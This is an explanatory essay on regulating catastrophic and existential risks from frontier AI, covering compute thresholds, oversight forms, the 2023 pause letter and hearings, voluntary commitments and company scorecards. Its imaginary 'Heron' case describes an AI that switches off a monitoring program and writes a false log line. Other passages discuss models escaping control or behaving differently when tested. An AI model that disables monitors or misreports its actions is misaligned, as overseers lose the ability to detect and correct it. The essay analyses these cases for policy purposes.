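# Regulating the existential risks of frontier AI: from voluntary commitments to formal oversight

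## Frontier AI, existential risk and the forms of oversight

Governments try to limit the gravest dangers of frontier AI, the most capable artificial intelligence systems, through promises, agreements and laws. In 2023 they mostly asked companies for promises. They then set up institutes to test new models with the companies' consent, and since 2024 the European Union and several American states have passed laws that bind developers. Fear of human extinction helped start these efforts, but the laws mostly refer to "catastrophic" or "systemic" risk, which includes many harms far short of extinction.

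### Frontier models and training compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer adjusts by running data through them until the outputs become useful. A model is general-purpose if it can do many unrelated tasks, such as writing software and answering medical questions, unlike a chess program, which only plays chess. The frontier moves every few months, so lawmakers need a measurable criterion to define it in a statute.

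Most regulators have chosen to base their thresholds on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, while California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated speed, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, a developer with 10,000 such chips would reach the EU threshold in a little over five weeks and the Californian one in about a year. In practice it would take longer, because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

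The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make smaller prediction errors as developers use more compute to train them. Models with smaller errors tend to have wider abilities, which tend to bring greater risk. A developer can also estimate the count before training begins, when there is no model to test, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms.

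Compute is still a crude measure. Capability is an imperfect guide to risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute as a less direct one. Heim and Koessler report that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. At the top of that range, a model that only just reached the European threshold could perform like one well above the Californian threshold. Better algorithms have a similar but slower effect. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine, then study those models more closely to decide which safeguards they need. That seems right, provided that someone carries out the closer study.

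At the US federal level, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a category of "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A test of hacking ability measures the danger more directly than a count of training operations. But it covers only one danger, and a developer cannot tell from the public text whether its model qualifies.

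### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large but survivable harm. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the statute's text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. If a model helped a small group make a pathogen, and the outbreak killed ten thousand people before health services contained it, that would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive.

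An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In the standard example, AI systems come to run armies, factories and communications, and humans lose the ability to correct them and never regain authority over them. This would be existential even if nobody died at first, because humanity could not try again.

California's definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths, and 50 people are less than one hundred-millionth of the world's population. A law with so low a threshold covers most extinction scenarios, but it imposes the same duties and penalties for them as for much smaller disasters. It may also miss some, because the definition requires a single incident and humans might surrender control gradually over many years without one.

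European law uses a third term, systemic risk. The AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that significantly affects the Union market, through the models' reach or through harm to such things as public health, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage, and it is broad enough to include existential risks and many others.

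People usually discuss two main routes to harm on this scale. The first is misuse, when a model gives someone who wants to do damage the skill to do it, typically with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The second is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. SB 53 covers both. Its list includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

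The way an AI disaster starts does not determine how severe it is. An engineered disease could in principle kill everyone, and a runaway program could do two billion dollars of damage before an engineer shuts it down. Still, much of the existential argument rests on loss of control, because a system that resists correction might keep people from repairing the first mistake. The worry has grown with the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. In a letter of November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, judged that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". According to The Straits Times, in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute forecast that capabilities could outrun people's ability to control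 them, but remained "highly uncertain".

### Seven forms of oversight

Governments can respond to these risks with varying degrees of compulsion. The scale below runs from the weakest form of oversight to the strongest, though real instruments often combine several forms.

| Form | Who decides | What the government learns | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | The company | Whatever the company chooses to tell | Criticism, but no specific legal penalty |
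| Testing by agreement | The company, after hearing from the testers | What its testers find with the time and access they get | No test, and the release can go ahead |
| Duty to disclose | The law fixes what the company must publish; the company decides on release | The company's own account of risks and safeguards | A fine or a lawsuit |
| Duty to report incidents | The company applies the legal definition; an authority reviews the report | What went wrong, after the event | A fine or a lawsuit |
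| Mandatory audit | An independent auditor judges the company's conduct | An outsider's view of whether the company keeps the rules | A breach of the law, with whatever penalty it sets |
| Licence before release | The regulator | The evidence that it demands beforehand | No lawful release |
| Shutdown power | The authority that holds the power | Nothing new from the power itself | Penalties or enforcement of the order |

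In an imaginary case, a company called Northgate, with annual revenue of two billion dollars, has trained a model called Heron using 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it in eight weeks. Northgate's tests show that Heron can break into well-defended computer networks. During ordinary coding work inside the company, Heron also switched off a monitoring program and wrote a false line in the log. An engineer noticed and repaired the monitor. The forms of oversight differ in who outside Northgate would hear about the false line and what they could do about it.

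Suppose first that Northgate has only made a promise, perhaps by joining the White House accord of September 2026. This is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). So an auditor might well see the false line, but Northgate could dismiss that auditor without facing any specific legal penalty. An audit under the accord therefore belongs at the bottom of the scale.

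In voluntary testing, government experts examine the model itself. Under Executive Order 14409, Northgate could give federal agencies access to Heron for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The testers would probably find the hacking ability, since the order's benchmark measures it. But they might never give Heron the long coding task in which it tampered with the monitor. If they found something alarming, they could warn Northgate, but Northgate could still release Heron. The Congressional Research Service points to the same weaknesses in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026): developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow and the review may be too short.

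California's SB 53 imposes a duty to disclose. Northgate counts as a "large frontier developer" under the law because its revenue exceeds $500 million. It must therefore publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments for Heron by the day of release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The false line should appear in that summary if Northgate's staff took it seriously enough to assess. The company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer, and only the state's attorney general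 can sue.

Northgate may have to report Heron's behaviour as a critical safety incident. California requires a report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Deception of the developer counts as a critical safety incident if the model uses it to subvert controls or monitoring, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Heron's behaviour meets the first two conditions, but the third is a matter of judgement, which Northgate is the first to make. If Northgate does report, the Office of Emergency Services reviews the case, but the Act gives the office no power to hold Heron back.

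A mandatory audit leaves less of that judgement to Northgate. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. An auditor with access to the records could find the false line and check whether Northgate handled it as its framework prescribes. Much depends on what the auditor has to examine, because a company that faithfully follows a poor framework can pass a compliance audit.

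Under a licence, Heron stays off the market until a regulator approves it. The regulator can ask Northgate to show that Heron will not tamper with its monitors, and if Northgate cannot or will not do so, Heron is not released. Licensing delays releases, including those of models that would have done no harm. A licence for release alone also does not cover internal use. Heron wrote the false line while Northgate was using it internally, before anyone had applied for a licence.

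The last form of oversight is the power to withdraw or switch off a model. Suppose criminals begin using Heron against hospitals three months after it goes on sale. Under *Article 93*, as the AI Act Service Desk publishes it, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although the article uses the word "request", the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces under *Article 94* lists such requests among the means of enforcing the Act. If Heron runs only on Northgate's servers, the company can cut off European customers in an afternoon. If Northgate has published the weights, other people have copies and a recall will not reach them all. An authority also depends on the tests, disclosures and incident reports lower down the scale to know when to act.

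The scale measures compulsion, and more compulsion does not always give officials more knowledge. AISI is the clearest case. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI's expertise but points out that it "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models, or any action when its assessment differs from the company's. California's SB 53, by contrast, binds developers but does not specify any test that a model must take or score that it must reach. A company has to state how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but the answer may be "not at all". British officials could therefore know more about Heron than Californian officials do, although only the Californians could take Northgate to court.

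### Where the three stand in December 2026

The US federal government formally relies on promises and on testing by agreement, and Executive Order 14409 states that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing. In practice, however, the administration required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service, which cites no statute for the step. Bills in Congress for audits and shutdown mechanisms have not become law. Several states go further. According to Tam, California's disclosure and reporting duties took effect in January 2026, and New York's law follows in January 2027.

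The European Union has the most formal oversight of frontier AI. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to notify the European Commission, evaluate their models and report serious incidents, and it lets the Commission seek a model's withdrawal. The Act does not require a general licence before release.

The United Kingdom has expert testers but no frontier AI law. In November 2026, the Commons committee proposed a separate regulator that could pause high-risk training, block deployment and suspend services, as the Society for Computers & Law reported in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. In a statement at the end of that month, published by 10 Downing Street as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

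## 2023: how extinction risk became a reason to regulate

In March 2023 a group of researchers and entrepreneurs asked AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. In the months that followed, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a warning about the risk of human extinction from AI, and one of them asked the US Senate to require licenses for AI companies. By November, 28 countries and the European Union had agreed on a declaration about the dangers of frontier AI.

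### The pause letter and the Senate hearing

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, issued the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter called on every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the companies did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to independent audit, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

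The signatories also wanted permanent institutions: new regulators for AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, audits and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Their concerns ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might "replace us" and the "loss of control of our civilization". The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. They quoted OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had come.

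The early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Elon Musk. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and the Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 by 5 May. These figures overstate agreement with the letter. The institute acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that not all signatories shared all its views, and that someone had maliciously added false names before the official launch. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who signed, later said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted a moratorium on releasing models at very large scale without outside review, rather than on training them.

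Marcus gave that explanation on 16 May 2023, when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but he rejected a "calendar-clock pause". He asked what the industry would do when the six months ended, and proposed standing rules instead. A new agency would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Independent auditors would check the results.

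Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where the threshold should be. Altman said training compute was the easiest measure, but he preferred a list of capabilities and suggested two: manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour, and helping to create novel biological agents. He told another senator that licensing was meant for models approaching artificial general intelligence (systems that match people across most intellectual work), not for what models could do in 2023.

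The other witnesses proposed different remedies. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines, and an agency that could recall products. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, doubted that an agency would stay independent of the companies it supervised and suggested letting people sue the companies instead.

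Extinction came up only briefly at the hearing, where most of the questions concerned elections, copyright, privacy and children. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear, Altman said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", without saying how. Senator John Kennedy was blunter and asked the witnesses to assume that some AI developers might use the technology "to kill all of us". The hearing gave licensing a prominent advocate, but nobody there explained how a licence would prevent extinction.

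### From "extinction" to "catastrophic"

Two weeks later, Altman signed a statement that did use the word "extinction". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the one-sentence statement on 30 May. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Other signatories included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and AI professors from Chinese universities. This time the organisers confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact.

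The sentence was deliberately short. According to its preamble, as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might help. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the organisers wrote that they hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss in mainstream politics.

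The one-sentence statement gives no probability, date or account of how AI would kill everyone. Signatories agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority but did not endorse any particular law, so they could favour licensing, a treaty or simply more research. The signatures are good evidence that leading scientists and executives took extinction seriously, but poor evidence of how likely it was. Critics soon objected that talk of extinction distracted from present harms and suited the largest companies.

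The United Kingdom then hosted governments at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, including those of the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. They agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". Its closest passage refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The declaration attributes this danger to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that AI systems might do something other than what people want. It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns, and adds that frontier AI may amplify disinformation.

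The two texts differ in substance as well as tone. The May statement names a specific outcome, human extinction. The other text's word, "catastrophic", can include extinction, but a government can accept it while believing that the worst case is a crippled power grid. This probably made it easier for so many governments to agree, but it also left them free to disagree later about what they had agreed to prevent.

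Their commitments were correspondingly modest. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop "respective risk-based policies", support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They said frontier developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans. The declaration does not call for a pause, licensing or a regulator, and it allows for different national approaches. On the second day a smaller group discussed testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries (China is not among them), the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

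### The case for acting before harm occurs

The public texts of 2023 contained more alarm than argument. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, made the fullest argument that year for binding rules. Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. The paper described "severe risks to public safety" and did not rest its case on extinction. Two articles in *Science* went further the next year: *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) and *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). These three papers and the arguments at the Senate hearing supply five premises for regulating before anyone is harmed.

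**Some harms cannot be corrected afterwards.** Governments usually make things safer by learning from mistakes. When a bridge falls, engineers find out why and governments update the building code. This works only if people survive and are still in charge. After extinction or a permanent loss of control, nobody could amend the law, so a useful rule has to come first. A needless rule is also a less serious mistake than a missing one, because a legislature can repeal a rule but cannot undo an extinction. Of the five premises, only this one needs an existential outcome for its full force, because the survivors of a lesser catastrophe could still change the rules.

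Taken alone, this premise would justify restricting almost any new technology, since people can nearly always imagine an irreversible disaster. Delay also does permanent harm. If a slower AI industry finds a cancer drug three years later, some patients will die in the meantime. The premise therefore needs evidence that the danger is real, and people later disputed how much evidence governments should demand. If the evidence is good enough, the premise supports the most compulsory forms of oversight, which are a licence before training or release and a power to shut a system down while people still control it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying capabilities appeared.

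Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argued that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods to obtain a reward people can withhold, and should control the resources needed to make them. Such an agent would have an incentive to stop people from withholding the reward. It would also have an incentive to behave well during tests if it could recognise them, so a good test result would prove little. If this is right, even a licence is too weak, because the regulator would be relying on evidence that the system could distort. But the argument covers a narrower class than frontier models in general, and a regulator would still have to define "sufficiently capable".

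**Liability deters poorly when the harm exceeds the company's worth.** Hawley's proposal would make companies pay for the damage they do. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion faces a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $50 million. Spending $200 million on a precaution that removes the risk would be worthwhile for society, but a company guided only by money would refuse.

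Liability fails completely in the case of extinction, because there would be no claimant, no court and no payment. The developer's owners would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but they would weigh that risk against profits that the other people in danger do not share. Liability also starts to fail long before extinction, at any harm large enough to bankrupt the developer. This is a reason for duties that a company can breach before anything goes wrong, such as a mandatory audit with a penalty for poor safeguards. Lawsuits still deter ordinary harms, and Hawley was right that the threat of litigation can change a company's conduct early. Marcus replied that a case can take a decade and that existing law has gaps in how it covers AI.

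**Competition can discourage careful testing.** Suppose Northgate, the imaginary developer of the previous section, and its rival Calder must each decide whether to spend three more months testing a model. If both test, each earns $100 million. If only one tests, it earns $50 million and the other earns $130 million. If neither does, each earns $80 million, because both must repair faults after release. Each company therefore earns $30 million more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so neither tests. A rule that made both test would leave each $20 million better off, before counting any benefit to the public.

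This premise applies to harms of any size, including those from faulty household appliances. It supports almost any rule that binds all competitors, from a duty to disclose to much stricter requirements, and it is a reason not to rely on promises. It could also explain why AI companies were asking for regulation, which surprised Senator Richard Durbin, who could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". A less innocent explanation is that large companies may benefit from rules that keep out smaller ones. Marcus warned at the same hearing that heavy rules could have this effect, and Altman himself said that the burden should fall on leaders such as OpenAI and Google rather than on start-ups.

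The weakness of a national law is that it binds only the companies within its jurisdiction. Blumenthal opposed a pause because he thought foreign adversaries would keep going. Altman thought the United States could use its influence over the supply of advanced chips to extend its rules abroad. He also cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, as a precedent.

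**Developers know more than the public.** OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release, according to Altman, but senators had to take the company's word for what it found. Marcus complained that outside scientists did not know what data OpenAI had used to train the model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore recommended disclosure duties, monitoring and whistleblower protection to give regulators "visibility". This argument applies to biased hiring tools as well as engineered pandemics. On its own, it justifies a duty to disclose or to report incidents, and perhaps access for outside testers, but not a power to block releases.

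**Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and spread.** Developers may not know what their own models can do, which complicates the premise about private knowledge. A language model is trained to predict the next word or part of a word, and it acquires broad abilities that nobody chose individually. Anderljung and colleagues identified three resulting problems: developers may miss a dangerous capability before release, they struggle to prevent misuse afterwards, and models can spread quickly beyond their control. Marcus gave an example from that spring, when OpenAI released plugins that connected ChatGPT to other services, a month after GPT-4 came out. Within weeks, someone outside the company had built Auto-GPT, a program that could access the internet and write its own code.

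A duty to disclose has to be paired with a duty to look for dangers, since a company can disclose only what it has discovered. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends that developers assess a model's dangerous capabilities and controllability, let external experts examine it, base the release decision on the results, and repeat the assessment if new information emerges. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) likewise begins its list of possible duties with risk assessments. Because published weights can spread beyond recall, there is also a stronger case for requiring a licence before a company publishes them. Help with a single biological weapon would be reason enough for these measures, even without a risk of extinction.

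Montgomery proposed regulating uses instead. That works when a bank relies on AI to refuse loans, because the harm comes from the use and the bank is already responsible for it, but it works badly for a model that can write a joke or a fraudulent election notice on request, as Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out. It also cannot deal with a model that escapes during training, before anyone has used it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted rules for models that could have dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone had found them yet. Such rules also cover models that turn out to be harmless. They conceded that models then on the market did not yet seem to pose severe risks of this kind, and that their definition was too imprecise for a statute.

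A government can justify disclosure, outside testing and audits without taking a view on human extinction. It can also justify licensing by the risk of lesser catastrophes, if they are likely enough and a model would be hard to withdraw after release. Extinction risk matters most to the case for banning a class of systems or stopping development on limited evidence. The word "catastrophic" in the Bletchley Declaration would have been a weak basis for such powers if the governments there had wanted them.

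### Nuclear power, aviation and medicines

Several senators treated licensing as ordinary. Lindsey Graham noted that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a federal commission. Peter Welch repeated the comparison, and Altman called it "a great analogy". The analogy fits the data centres that train frontier models, which are large, expensive and hard to hide, much like reactors, so a regulator could find and inspect them. The trained model, however, is a file that a thief could run elsewhere. The analogy therefore supports regulating training and the security of the weights more than it supports licensing release. It is also weaker because engineers can calculate fairly well how a reactor will behave, whereas Marcus told the senators that even the makers of AI systems did not entirely understand how they worked.

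The Center for AI Safety compared the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war, a danger that states have limited through treaties and deterrence. A domestic licensing office would contribute little to either.

Aviation is a different kind of model. Regulators certify an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, and investigators study each crash to help manufacturers and airlines prevent another. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues cited aviation, medical devices and defence software as fields where companies must make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. But much of aviation's safety came from studying accidents, the worst of which killed hundreds of people. AI regulators can learn from small failures and near misses in the same way, which is a good argument for incident reports, but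 they could not learn from a first accident that killed everyone.

Marcus preferred to compare AI with medicines. A drug company tests a compound on a few volunteers, then on larger groups, and must show that the benefits outweigh the harms. Marcus wanted similar caution with AI, so that a company might release a model to a million or ten million people, but not to a hundred million without outside review. This would catch common faults, such as bad medical advice, but would be much less reliable against rare misuse. If one user in ten million wants to build a biological weapon, a trial with 10,000 ordinary users has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a person. Testers would have to look for the dangerous ability deliberately. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues also feared that advanced agents could recognise a test and act differently in it, which a drug cannot do.

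All three industries show that societies accept mandatory approval before use when failures can kill, and that industries can survive it. They also show how much licensing depends on expertise. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that even if Congress created ten new agencies, the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had enough money and scientists. Aviation inspectors work from detailed standards for wings and engines, but no comparable standards for frontier models existed in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues listed a process for setting them as the first building block of regulation.

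## 2023 to 2026: what companies promised and whether they kept it

While Congress debated licences in 2023, the Biden administration asked AI companies for promises, which needed no vote. Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House that July. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the much harder promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not bring below a limit set in advance. This promise matters most for existential risk because it would stop a dangerous model before anyone used it, but it has lasted less well than the easier ones.

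### Eight commitments to the White House

President Biden announced the first commitments on 21 July 2023. The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). In September the White House (2023) announced eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024.

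The companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. Finally, they agreed to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

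The red-teamers were to look for some of the gravest risks directly, testing whether a model could help with biological and chemical weapons, hack, or copy itself. But none of the eight commitments specified a test result that would keep a model off the market. The July text also covered only models more powerful than any then released, which excluded GPT-4. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), another law firm's commentary, suggested that the commitments might serve as a framework for later government action.

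### The Seoul promise to stop

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 filled the gap about test results, at least on paper. The sixteen signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted that some came from China and the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

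According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless it took countermeasures. It would measure its models' risks and take steps to keep them below the thresholds. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies agreed to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

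Northgate, the imaginary developer of the model Heron, could apply the mechanism to biological weapons like this. It writes in its framework that it will not tolerate a model that enables a person with an ordinary science degree to make a dangerous virus. It then gives volunteers with such degrees harmless laboratory problems that call for the same skills. Half the volunteers work with Heron and half without it. If those with Heron do far better, Northgate adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers and tightens security around the model's weights. It then pays experts to try to break through the filter. If they keep succeeding and Northgate has no better defence, it must shelve Heron.

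Northgate alone chooses the threshold, designs the test and judges whether the filter is good enough. Its rival, Calder, could sign the same promise, set a threshold ten times as high and release a similar model without breaking its word. Companies that signed the Seoul text agreed to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but the text gave nobody the power to overrule them.

### Safety frameworks in practice

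Anthropic had published a framework of this kind eight months before Seoul. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 consisted of if-then rules that required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model's abilities passed a certain level. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about later models. Anthropic (2026) recalled in a review of the policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

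The rules changed what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, which mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons, it developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

Companies found it harder to decide whether a model had passed a threshold than to write the threshold. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. That was prudent for one company, but inconclusive results give rivals and governments little reason to act.

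Anthropic has also reported breaches of its own rules. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to leave the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and they do look minor. It responded partly by changing the rules, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six on the ground that rushed tests were worse. This may well be true. Still, a company that writes its own rules can usually find a good reason to relax one it has broken, and outsiders learned of these lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them.

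### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check of the 2023 promises. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

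The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple scored lowest with 13. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; two shared information with government |
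| Protecting weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Marking AI-made content | 92% | Companies that made no sound or images could get full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Two companies showed that they empowered their safety teams |
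| Help with society's great challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |

The figure for protecting model weights is uncertain because the paper's text gives Palantir no points on this commitment, while its chart gives the company full marks. Either way, this was the worst result of the eight commitments. Weak protection matters for catastrophic risk because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

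A score of zero for security does not mean that a company left its model weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and a careful company might keep its defences secret. Scores can just as easily be too high. A company that makes neither sound nor images could receive four of the 30 points for marking them, which adds 13 percentage points to its total. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. They chose to credit constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

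The scores also do not measure whether the promises changed what companies did. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group scored higher because its ordinary business practices suited the commitments better. Every company described its models' capabilities, for example, which companies would do anyway to sell them. To measure the effect of a promise, a researcher would need to know what the same company would have done without it. The study is strongest as evidence of how little an outsider could verify eighteen months after the first promises. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role and require regular public reports.

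The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, grades companies on a wider set of practices. Its Summer 2026 index used public data and information from companies to assess nine of them in six categories, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*). Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the previous edition, a panel of academics and governance experts gave all eight companies assessed Ds and Fs for existential safety (Fortune, December 2025).

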